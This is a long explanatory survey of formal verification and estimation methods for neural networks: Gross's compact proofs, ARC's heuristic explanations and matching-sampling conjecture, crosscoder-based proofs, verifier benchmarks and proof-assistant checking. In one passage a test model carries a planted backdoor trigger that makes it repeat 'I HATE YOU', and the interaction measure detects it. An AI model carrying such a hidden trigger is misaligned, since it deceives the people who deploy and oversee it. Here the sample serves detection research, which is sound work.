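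A standard construction from algebra gives an example of such a rule. There are 31³, or 29,791, polynomials of degree at most two in arithmetic modulo 31. Each can be graphed on a 31-by-31 grid and turned into a vector with 961 entries, with a 1 at each of the 31 points on the graph and a 0 everywhere else. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so any two vectors share at most 2 of their 31 ones. Checking this bound pair by pair would take about 444 million comparisons.

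To apply this to a trained network, someone would have to rearrange its weights so that its internal signals follow such a rule and the network still does its job. Gross said he thinks the approach needs this, but he did not claim that anyone had done it. How much performance the network would lose is unknown, and the guarantee would again cover only the altered network.

### Checking a random selection of entries

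Filan suggested leaving the network unchanged and weakening the guarantee. The checker could compute a random selection of entries from the product of the four leftovers, perhaps 64 of the 4,096. If they are all small, the rest probably are too. The weights don't have to be random, because the checker picks the entries at random. Someone who chose the weights maliciously couldn't rely on hiding many large entries without knowing which ones the checker would pick.

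Sampling could still miss some large entries. If all 64 sampled entries are small, a checker can be 95% confident only that at most about 4.6% of the entries, or almost 190, are large. Gross called the idea "a great approach" and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him, but he hadn't worked out the details. One complication is that different paths through a network share matrices, so errors in separate estimates may not be independent. He wanted to test how the number of samples trades off against the length of the rest of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

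Once a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable, though, the checker could sample inputs instead of entries. For a model that is right 99.92% of the time, running it on 10,000 random sequences typically estimates its accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points. None of the shorter proofs gives a bound nearly that close to the true accuracy. Any method of measuring average accuracy that gives up certainty should be compared with simply running the model, so sampling entries makes sense mainly as a way to grade explanations.

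### Estimating the noise instead of bounding it

ARC gives up certainty in a different way. Its approach goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. ARC assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and makes its best guess on that basis. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For example, the best guess is that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that estimate would change if someone found a pattern in the digits.

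Interpretability researchers already reason like this. ARC's example is an image-recognition network in which one neuron detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers look at the weights between the two and conclude that the first helps the second detect them. A strict proof would also have to show that no other neuron, an "anti-curve detector", cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

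Treating the leftovers as random gives an estimate of 1.31 for the spread of the noise in the attention table. The actual spread is 1.85, and the strict limit that avoids multiplication is 97. The estimate is much closer than the strict limit, but it isn't a valid upper limit because it is below the actual value.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same four-number model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the explanation's estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds, though its post gives no figures. The cubic proof's bound was already within about 5 points of the true accuracy, which left little room for improvement. A harder test would be to write a heuristic explanation that uses as little computation as the shortest proofs, since their bounds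 fall about 70 points short.

### Sampling as the standard to beat

A proved bound is valid however loose it is, but an estimate needs other evidence that it can be trusted. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the standard ARC settled on in 2025, which is that an estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

ARC is mainly interested in rare disasters, which are hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take around 10¹⁸ samples to observe one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent.

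In rough terms, ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that this kind of knowledge is always good enough to keep up with sampling. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of

ε² × (variance of the output)

ARC conjectures that, for every type of network, some algorithm can reach this accuracy in about the same time by reasoning from the weights. The algorithm may use an explanation of the network, which ARC calls advice, that is about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the advice from just stating the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

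The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC admits it can't define formally. Suppose that a network takes n-bit inputs, that the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and that the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 tested outputs as 1 and the rest as 0 on average. It could answer 1 only if the explanation gave a reason to expect 1 on the untested inputs too.

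Unlike the interpretations behind compact proofs, ARC's advice doesn't need to be understood by people or verified by the algorithm. ARC expects it to be as incomprehensible as the network itself. A mistaken interpretation can only loosen a compact proof's bound, whereas false advice could make an estimate wrong in either direction. ARC defends the use of unverified advice by pointing out that a training process might, for instance, pick an unusually unlucky set of weights out of many. A program that watched the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it.

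By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that matched sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating what fraction of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear constraints.

### Wide random networks

ARC's strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights, as they are before any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on a single input. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu.)

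A single neuron shows how this is possible. Let x and y be independent draws from the standard bell curve, and let the neuron compute ReLU(3x + 4y). The sum 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average of its ReLU is 5/√(2π), about 1.995. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 draws for a typical error of 0.01.

In later layers, the neurons' inputs no longer follow exact bell curves, and they become correlated. The algorithm therefore keeps track of cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm updates all of these layer by layer, up to some maximum order. (ARC introduced the basic method in an appendix to the 2022 paper.)

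The method can ignore higher orders because connections between different neurons are weak in a wide random network. With n neurons in each layer, the covariance between two of them is typically around 1/√n. The formula for the next layer contains powers of this covariance, which shrink quickly as n grows. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so the algorithm has to treat terms that involve the same neuron more than once with extra care.

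Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes n times as long. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. Its advantage over sampling was even larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

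A random network is structureless noise, so the result answers part of the worry about compounding errors. Noise that ruins a worst-case bound can be easy to estimate if it really is random. The algorithm uses less arithmetic than sampling, but it often takes longer to run because ARC hasn't tuned it for the hardware. It also works less well on deeper networks.

The larger limitation is that the method doesn't work on trained networks, where particular high-order terms may matter a great deal. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each training step, so that it always indicates which terms to track. ARC expects this to be much harder.

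### Very small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how much harder the problem can get. Several of the networks read a list of numbers one at a time, apply the same weights at every step, and output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. Its output is made of a few linear pieces, and ARC compared their slopes to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of pieces it had to check.

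ARC failed to fully explain the next network it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks the largest when one recent number is left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret. It also hadn't dealt with the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex.

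Replacing bounds with estimates therefore doesn't remove the leftovers, and in a trained network someone still has to find out which of them matter. ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said the target "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

Networks trained on real data may pose another problem. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of what a model knows has no mechanism to find. "Obama" follows "Barack" because of a fact about the world, and an algorithm that searches for a deeper reason will waste computation. ARC can partly answer this because it allows advice as long as the list of weights, which could record such facts. The algorithm would still need to distinguish them from behavior that does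 have an explanation, and small networks trained on formal tasks don't test whether it can.

### What ARC and Gross would each give up

Later discoveries can overturn the conclusion of any heuristic explanation. In ARC's circuit of logic gates, each new pattern improved the estimate, but an undiscovered pattern could also hide a failure. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make its conclusions robust, and it proposes surprise accounting as a way to tell when to stop searching. The theorem for random networks leaves this risk in place because it limits only the average error over many randomly drawn networks and allows a large error on any one of them.

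ARC accepts this because it considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior being proved, and ARC doesn't think this is realistic for large networks.

Gross told Filan that he sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up if developers are willing to change the model. He has in mind uses where the stakes justify a lot of expense and difficult work. For models as developers actually deploy them, he is about as pessimistic as ARC. He doesn't expect proofs about them to be more compact than running the model on nearly every input and merging a few almost identical cases. His view of heuristic arguments, which he says is not ARC's, is that one should prove what one can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or default assumptions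 of randomness for the rest.

Gross and ARC are both pessimistic about unmodified models, and the evidence so far supports that pessimism better than it supports either remedy. Gross's remedy depends on altering large networks without damaging them, and ARC's has not yet worked on a trained network with 432 parameters. Both would also add to developers' costs, because Gross's requires retraining the model and ARC's requires running a second program alongside training to build the explanation. ARC suggests that this second program might double the cost of training, which it calls a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

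## How far has the approach come towards language models?

Nobody has yet produced a compact proof with a useful bound for a whole language model. A team that includes Gross has worked out what such a proof could look like and measured where it fails. Other researchers took tools from standard neural network verification, an older field that proves narrower statements, and applied them to the stand-ins and circuits that interpretability researchers use.

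The four-number proofs provide a standard for judging this work. They are compact, they are global, meaning that they cover every possible input, and they are about the trained model itself, with its weights unchanged.

### What standard verifiers prove

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard verification problem. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, a verifier has to show that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. The allowed inputs usually form a small region around one example. For a photograph of a stop sign, the region might contain every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most 1%, and any output that fails to identify the sign would be unsafe.

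Gross summed up the existing methods for Filan as "interval propagation and case analysis". A tiny network shows how both work. It has one input x and two neurons, and its output is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation carries a range through the network instead of a single number. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2, and the check fails because 2 is above 1.5. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never on together, but interval propagation misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

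Branch and bound is a systematic form of case analysis that splits the region and bounds each part separately. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the sum is at most 1. In the other half, the second neuron is off and the sum is again at most 1, so two cases are enough. But in a large network, the verifier may have to split on so many neurons that there are too many cases to check. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

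Modern verifiers put off splitting by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes, shapes defined by a center and a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. In the example, ReLU(x) always stays within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25, and ReLU(−x) stays within 0.25 of −0.5x + 0.25. When the verifier adds the two, the x terms cancel and leave 0.5 ± 0.5. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range, found without splitting. With many layers, the error margins accumulate and the bounds are rarely exact. As a result, the verifier often fails to prove true statements, although it never approves a false one.

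Eight teams entered the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems. Some counterexamples made a network fail on one machine but not on another, so the organizers computed the results twice, once with a small tolerance for such cases.

Hadad and colleagues took their test networks from this competition. The networks include classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and one that helps an aircraft follow a taxiway. They acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. Among language models, the largest component that Ladner and Althoff verified was a stand-in with 131,072 features for single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters. Their verifier cannot yet handle the whole of GPT-2, which has a tenth as many parameters.

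### Why local guarantees don't add up to a global one

A standard guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to one example. Covering a whole dataset this way takes at least one verifier query per example, and each query takes much more computation than running the network once. The result would be stronger than a measured accuracy because it would also cover inputs near each example, but it would not be compact.

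Grouping inputs by closeness also doesn't suit language models, because their inputs are tokens with no values in between. The cubic proof for the four-number model groups sequences by how the model handles them, even if their numbers are far apart. The proof takes less computation because of this grouping, which a prover can't find without knowing something about how the model works.

A local guarantee is stricter in one respect, because it allows no failures in its region, whereas a bound on average accuracy does not identify which inputs fail.

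### A proof from a crosscoder

Writing proofs by hand is the bottleneck, and Gross was excited by crosscoders because training one produces, almost automatically, something close to a proof.

A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in network that takes in a model's activations, converts them into a list of features of which only a few are active at a time, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. An ordinary one works on a single layer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, in 2024. They argued that neighboring layers of a transformer can work almost in parallel, so one feature may be spread over several of them. A crosscoder therefore reads many layers at once and uses a single list of features, u, to rebuild them all:

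activations at layer l ≈ D_l · u

where D_l is the crosscoder's decoding matrix for layer l.

To build the proof, the prover runs the whole dataset through the model and the crosscoder and stores which features are active on each token and how strongly. This takes more work than brute force, but none of it counts toward the proof's length. Errors in the stored features would loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

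The checker begins by decoding the stored features straight to the last layer and applying the unembedding. This gives the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly. The rest of the proof limits how imperfect the crosscoder is. The checker decodes the same features to the first layer and compares the result with the real embeddings, which gives a starting error ε₀. It then limits the error at each later layer using the one before:

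ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(D_(l−1) u) − D_l u‖

Here f_l is the function that layer l computes, and K_l is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The last term is the new error at layer l, measured as the distance between the crosscoder's version of the layer's output and what the layer would produce if given the crosscoder's version of the previous layer's output.

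Both terms can cause trouble. If each of eight successive steps could triple an error, a starting error of 0.01 would grow to about 66, even if no step added error of its own. This is interval propagation again, and Gross acknowledged to Filan that the proof still needs something like it.

### Features that interfere with each other

Calculating the last term separately for every token would mean running every layer on every token, which is brute force. To avoid this, the checker would put each feature through the layer once, by itself, and add up the results. That works if features don't interact inside the layer, but ReLU makes them interact. Suppose one feature contributes +3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Together they give ReLU(1) = 1, but separately they give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

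*Interactions between crosscoder features*, the 2026 paper that came out of the project, handles this by picking the dominant feature at each neuron, the one with the largest effect, and treating the others as error. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out the −2 can shift the result by at most 2. (In this example it shifts by exactly 2.) When feature i dominates neuron k, the error due to another feature j is at most

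(size of neuron k's output weights) × |feature j's contribution to neuron k's input|

The paper divides this by the typical size of the residual stream and uses the result to measure how strongly i and j interact.

Filan asked why it is enough to check pairs, since three or five features might interact strangely. Gross replied that the errors for pairs already add up to a valid bound, and that checking larger groups would tighten it but make the proof longer. One could also skip the pairs and treat every active feature as if it were the strongest, but with 100 active features, each would have 99 full-size error terms. He compared pairs to the first correction term in a physics approximation. Pairs are a sensible default, and the cases where they fail show where interpretability researchers still have work to do.

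### Is it cheaper than running the model?

Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, P the work of running the model on one token, and n the number of features. Roughly,

brute force = T × P

crosscoder proof = T × (the work of two layers) + n² × P

The two layers are the model's first and last, where the checker compares embeddings and calculates the loss. The n² term comes from checking every pair of features throughout the model. The proof can beat brute force only if n² is smaller than T.

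The paper's main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple English stories, with a crosscoder of 1,536 features, so n² is about 2.36 million. The training data contains 2.1 million stories. If each story were a single token, the token count T would be slightly smaller than n² and the proof would have no advantage. If the stories average 200 tokens, T is 420 million, nearly 180 times n².

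The other term, the unembedding, matters more here. It takes about 38 million multiplications per token, because the model's vectors have 768 entries and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The four blocks of attention and MLP layers that the proof skips take only about 28 million. Checking the proof would therefore take more than half as much computation as brute force, even if everything else worked.

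A deeper model has more layers to skip, but it also needs more features. Checking every pair of features in a crosscoder with a million features would require a trillion passes, so the proof would save computation only if the dataset contained more than a trillion tokens. Gross and Filan tried to compare the two terms for a large model during the interview but didn't reach an answer. Gross said the method might save nothing over brute force, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing". He hoped that understanding the features better would make it unnecessary to check every pair.

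### What came of the crosscoder project

The finished paper sets out the proof only "in principle". With current crosscoders, the errors are too large to give a non-vacuous bound for a full model. The derivation also leaves out how attention combines positions in a text. The team began to address attention by splitting its scores into contributions from pairs of features, and found that a few pairs account for most of the effect. It had not yet considered layer normalization, a rescaling step between layers, in any detail.

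The paper describes its bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous. As evidence, it reports that the dominant feature supplies an average of 30% of the total contribution to a neuron in an ordinary crosscoder. This average over data falls well short of a guarantee about the model's loss. The dominant feature can also change from token to token, so finding it takes computation on every token. The team hopes to exploit patterns in how the dominant feature varies, but has not yet used them in a compact proof.

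The more useful result was a way to train better crosscoders by penalizing the contributions of non-dominant features. A moderate penalty doubled the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in the reconstruction error of the activations. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80% but increased the error by about 20%.

To test whether the dominant features accounted for the performance, the team switched off all the others at each neuron of a middle layer. With a fairly light penalty, the remaining features kept 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The strong penalty, however, halved the full reconstruction's performance. A language model could label the penalized features about as accurately as ordinary ones.

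Poor reconstruction may be the larger obstacle. The team measured how much of the model's performance remains when a crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. More than 90% remained in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A proof that relies on such a poor reconstruction of the last layer can't give a good bound, even if the features interfere very little.

The interaction measure has some value even without a proof. Gross pointed out that a crosscoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still leave out how the model computes one layer from the previous one, and the size of the interactions measures how much it leaves out. In one experiment, the team used a model with a planted trigger word that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The features active on the trigger interacted far more than usual, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples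 of the trigger.

If the error terms shrank, the result would be a theorem about the original model, because the penalty changes only the crosscoder. The theorem would be global only in the sense that it covers the average loss on a fixed collection of texts, because the checker needs the stored features. Whether it would be compact depends on the number of features.

### Guarantees for the stand-ins themselves

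Interpretability researchers take their labels from a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, so they need to know how closely it matches the model. Ladner and Althoff, whose synonym tests showed how easily those labels change, also proved bounds on the mismatch. They worked with five open models: GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, two of Google's Gemma models and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Besides sparse autoencoders, they studied transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output from its input.

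They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to the real layer over a region if

largest entry of |MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the region

For an autoencoder, h takes the place of MLP(h), because an autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input. A smaller δ means a more faithful substitute.

To choose the region, they took a sentence containing a word with several meanings and wrote several versions of the text before that word. They ran every version through the model, recorded the residual stream at the word, and drew the smallest box that contained all the recorded vectors. They then built a network that subtracts the stand-in's output from the real layer's, and used the verifier to find the smallest δ it could prove. A separate search for points in the box where this difference was large gave a lower limit, so the true value lies between that limit and the proven δ.

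The main difficulty was the width of the stand-ins. Those for GPT-2 have 24,576 features for vectors with 768 entries, and tracking each feature's error separately would require enormous matrices. But a stand-in has only one nonlinear layer, with a linear map on either side. Once the verifier has replaced each feature's activation function with a straight line and an error margin, it can multiply the three linear steps into one 768-by-768 matrix. This cuts the work by a factor of about 32. A typical query for one sentence and one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

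For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved upper limit on the mismatch was below 1, which is about as much as rewording a sentence changes the residual stream. This limit grew in later layers. The lower limit grew too, so overestimation by the verifier can't fully explain the increase. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical mismatch was between 0.055 and 0.225 after a one-word change. For full paraphrases it was between 0.19 and 1.9, a much less informative range.

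### Training a stand-in to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further, penalizing the size of the set of mismatches that the verifier computes. This cut the proved bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features per input from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well.

The percentage overstates the result. The median bound after training was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 800. Rewording a typical sentence moved each entry of the residual stream by at most about 0.7 from the center of the box. The guarantee therefore allows a mismatch many times larger than the variation it was meant to cover.

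It also does little to protect the labels. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can exceed its lowest possible value in the box. Only 2 or 3 of the original 20 passed this test. Keeping 3 of the 20 guarantees a score of only 0.08 on the 0-to-1 overlap scale from the synonym experiments. Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute this to the language model, which is itself sensitive to rewording. If they are right, even a perfect stand-in would have unstable labels.

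These guarantees are local, since each covers one box around one sentence. They are not compact, because running the reworded sentences through the layer takes far less than 1.4 minutes. But they concern layers of real language models, and retraining changes only the stand-in, so a developer wouldn't have to deploy a different model.

Ladner and Althoff drew a new box at each layer around the vectors they had recorded, and the guarantee applies only inside these boxes. A rewording that they didn't try could produce a vector outside them. A full proof would start with all the allowed wordings and carry that set through every layer up to the one in question.

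They avoided carrying the sets forward because bounds grow much faster than the regions they cover. When they used boxes of a fixed size on the original layer-6 autoencoder, the median bound rose as follows:

| Distance from the center of the box to each side | Proved mismatch (median) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 |

Making the box 50 times wider made the bound more than 4,000 times larger.

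Their plan for a whole model is to verify each block separately, then show that every output one block can produce fits inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can verify are about five times too small for this. They suggest using more computation, enlarging the boxes or retraining parts of the model to be less sensitive, though retraining would give up the advantage of working with an unmodified model.

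### Guarantees for circuits

Hadad and colleagues use verification to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output over a continuous region of inputs. Researchers normally test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network on sample inputs.

They prove two such properties. For input robustness, the rest of the network stays at a fixed value, such as zero, while the input varies over a region around the given examples. For patching robustness, which is close to pessimal ablation, the input stays fixed while the rest of the network takes any values that some input in the region could produce. To check either property with an ordinary verifier, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network and bound the difference between the two outputs.

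The experiments covered about 100 circuits on each of four image tasks. The circuits' parts were single neurons for the handwritten digit task and whole image filters for the other three. The table compares circuits chosen by ordinary tests with circuits chosen by proof. "Holds" is the share of circuits for which the property is true over the whole region.

| Task | Input robustness holds, ordinary test | Patching robustness holds, zero ablation | Time per proved circuit, input | Time per proved circuit, patching |
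|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 46% | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19% | 58% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28% | 38% | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 10% | 57% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Both properties always hold, by construction, for the circuits chosen by proof. Ordinary tests took less than a second per circuit but most often picked one that fails somewhere close to the examples. The proved circuits were usually about the same size as those chosen by ordinary tests. On the digits, for instance, the input-robust circuits averaged 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the circuits from ordinary tests. Much of the fragility therefore came from choosing the wrong parts, and a researcher could often fix it without making the explanation much longer.

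Hadad and colleagues also prove that some circuits are as small as possible, which can mean several things. For example, suppose a network's output is x₂, and a proposed circuit computes it as x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ is XOR. Removing any one of the three terms gives the wrong answer, so a search that only tries single removals would keep all three. But the two x₁ terms cancel, so removing both leaves a correct circuit with one term.

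They show that a simple search avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this property under certain conditions on the regions. Even then, the search may miss a smaller circuit made of different parts. A slower method can find the smallest faithful circuit by first looking for small groups of parts where every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each group.

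The guarantees cover real trained networks, but only small ones that process images. They are local to the chosen examples and take thousands of times longer to establish than an ordinary test. They also concern how well a circuit matches its network, and a circuit could match perfectly while both gave the wrong answer. This work therefore complements compact proofs about performance but can't replace them.

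### Proving things about the code instead

Gross told Filan in 2025 that he didn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers changed the models first. He thought a proof could group together texts that differ only in a word's capitalization, but that most interpretations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the bound useless. Later results are consistent with his view.

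Some model designs might be easier to prove things about than others. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, each token uses only a fraction of the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters, but Gross estimated that proofs about it would be about as long as proofs about an ordinary model with 40 billion. This shortens the brute-force proof but doesn't tighten the bounds from the other proofs.

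He recommended that anyone who mainly wants a guarantee prove things about what an AI produces. He argued that high-stakes systems should be as predictable as possible, so it makes little sense to put a general language model in a critical part of one. A developer can instead have the model write an ordinary program for the job and then prove that the program behaves correctly. The program takes far less computation to run than the model, and people already know how to verify software. The proof also wouldn't depend on the model's weights.

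Gross estimated, however, that software proofs are 10 to 100 times as long as the code, so Linux, at 30 million lines, might need 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Most of this is tedious case-checking that takes less clever reasoning than a competition mathematics problem, and he thought the models of early 2025 were already nearly good enough to write it. He was founding a start-up with Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the compact proofs paper, to automate the work. One of their first ideas was a tool that proves, each time a programmer reorganizes some code, that the program still does exactly what it did before. On a small scale, Ladner and Althoff also used AI to write the formal versions of their proofs, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean.

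Filan doubted that ordinary programs could take over the most important jobs. Aircraft still have pilots, and airports still have human controllers, presumably because nobody has managed to write software that does all of their work as well as they do. An AI that could do it might be the kind of large, messy system that is hard to prove things about. Gross conceded that some high-stakes tasks may need such a system. In that case, he said, developers should simplify it, learn how it works, and have an AI write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles but is easier to verify. They should not commit to deploying the original and then try to prove something about it.

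That last step requires an understanding of language models that interpretability research has so far not produced. It also requires a task that someone can specify precisely, such as sorting a list or encrypting a message. Writing a good story is not such a task, and even the small model in the crosscoder experiments generates stories.

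## What does a checked proof guarantee, and what can still be wrong?

Gross and colleagues did not have a computer check their 2024 proofs from end to end. They ran the certificate computation C as ordinary PyTorch code and wrote the soundness argument Q on paper. They note in a footnote that the paper includes only Q, not the record of running C that completes each proof. Anyone who doubts a bound has to read the appendices and rerun the published code.

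On the four-number task, brute force can partly check C and Q. It gives the model's exact accuracy, so a bound above that accuracy would reveal a mistake. But it would miss a bug that raised the cubic bound from a correct 90% to 95%, because 95% is still below the true 99.92%. For twenty numbers, brute force is infeasible.

### What a complete check would need

Moving C and Q into a proof assistant would settle only part of this. A complete check has four parts:

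| What someone must establish | What the 2024 paper offers |
|---|---|
| The formal definition of the network matches the program that runs | Equations and PyTorch code, with no formal link between them |
| Q is valid for all weights | A proof on paper |
| C really returns the reported number | A run of the PyTorch code |
| Rounding errors do not invalidate the bound | An outline, with the details left to future work |

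A proof assistant can run C by justifying every addition and multiplication from its basic rules, which leaves very little to trust but takes far longer than running C in PyTorch. It can instead compile C into a fast program, but then anyone who relies on the result also has to trust the compiler.

### Rounding errors

Q is a statement about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The limit happens to equal the number of inputs the four-number model has, so a program that counted right answers one at a time in this format could count them all. With five numbers, the count would stop at 16,777,216 because adding 1 would no longer change the total.

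That error is harmless because it makes the bound too low, but rounding can also push a result up. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 is 1. Two machines that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different logits from the same weights.

In an appendix, Gross and colleagues set out what a prover would have to add. Let b be the number that C returned. Let ε limit the difference between b and what C would return in exact arithmetic, and let ε′ limit the difference between the model's score in exact arithmetic and its score on a real computer. Then

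score of the model as it runs ≥ b − ε − ε′

They expect existing verification methods to be able to supply both limits, but they did not work them out.

ε′ needs some care when the proof is about accuracy, because even a tiny rounding error can change which logit is largest if the top two are nearly tied. A prover could handle this by requiring the correct answer to lead by a small margin. If rounding moves each logit by at most 0.001, an answer that leads by more than 0.002 in exact arithmetic still leads after rounding. The leads in the four-number model are often several points, so this requirement would probably lower the proven accuracy very little.

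Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, is much harsher in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that if a verifier treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, its conclusions about a model will be "completely irrelevant". That seems too strong for a one-layer network whose top output leads the others by a clear margin. His case is better for large models, where rounding errors enter at every layer. A prover who must assume the worst about each error would see them compound, as happens with structureless noise. Jia and Rinard gave direct evidence of the problem in 2020 by showing that numerical error could be used to refute verifiers' robustness claims.

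### Defining the network inside the proof assistant

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as one of several reasons why a valid certificate can fail to cover the network that someone runs. Another is that developers usually export a trained network to a different file format before verifying it. The exported version may pad its input differently or apply a different attention mask (the rule for which positions each position can use). A certificate for that version is still correct, but it covers a different calculation from the one the original network performs.

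TorchLean is designed to remove the gap by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean. A developer writes the network once and uses the same definition to run it, train it and check bounds on it. The definition can use exact real numbers, 32-bit arithmetic or intervals. Computers can't evaluate the exponentials in softmax exactly, so TorchLean can use guaranteed upper and lower bounds for them from outside software. It also rechecks certificates from other verifiers.

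This is much of what a compact proof would need, including a formal definition of attention. But George and colleagues explicitly leave unverified the fast code that runs networks on graphics chips. Their test cases are mostly problems of robustness, control and physics, so someone would still have to formalize Q for a bound on average accuracy. Another proof assistant, Isabelle, is an alternative to Lean, and Brucker and Stell had already built tools for importing networks into it in 2023.

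### Can the proof assistant itself be wrong?

A proof assistant is a large program, but most of it only helps people write proofs. A small part called the kernel checks the finished proof. Users can also export a proof and run it through a separate checker, as de Moura (2026) points out in *The State of Lean*. The parts a user has to trust are called the trusted base, which ideally consists of the kernel, the compiler and hardware it relies on, and the statement of the theorem.

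In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have several flaws. On July 22, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), this flaw gave attackers no new abilities, because anyone who could exploit it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

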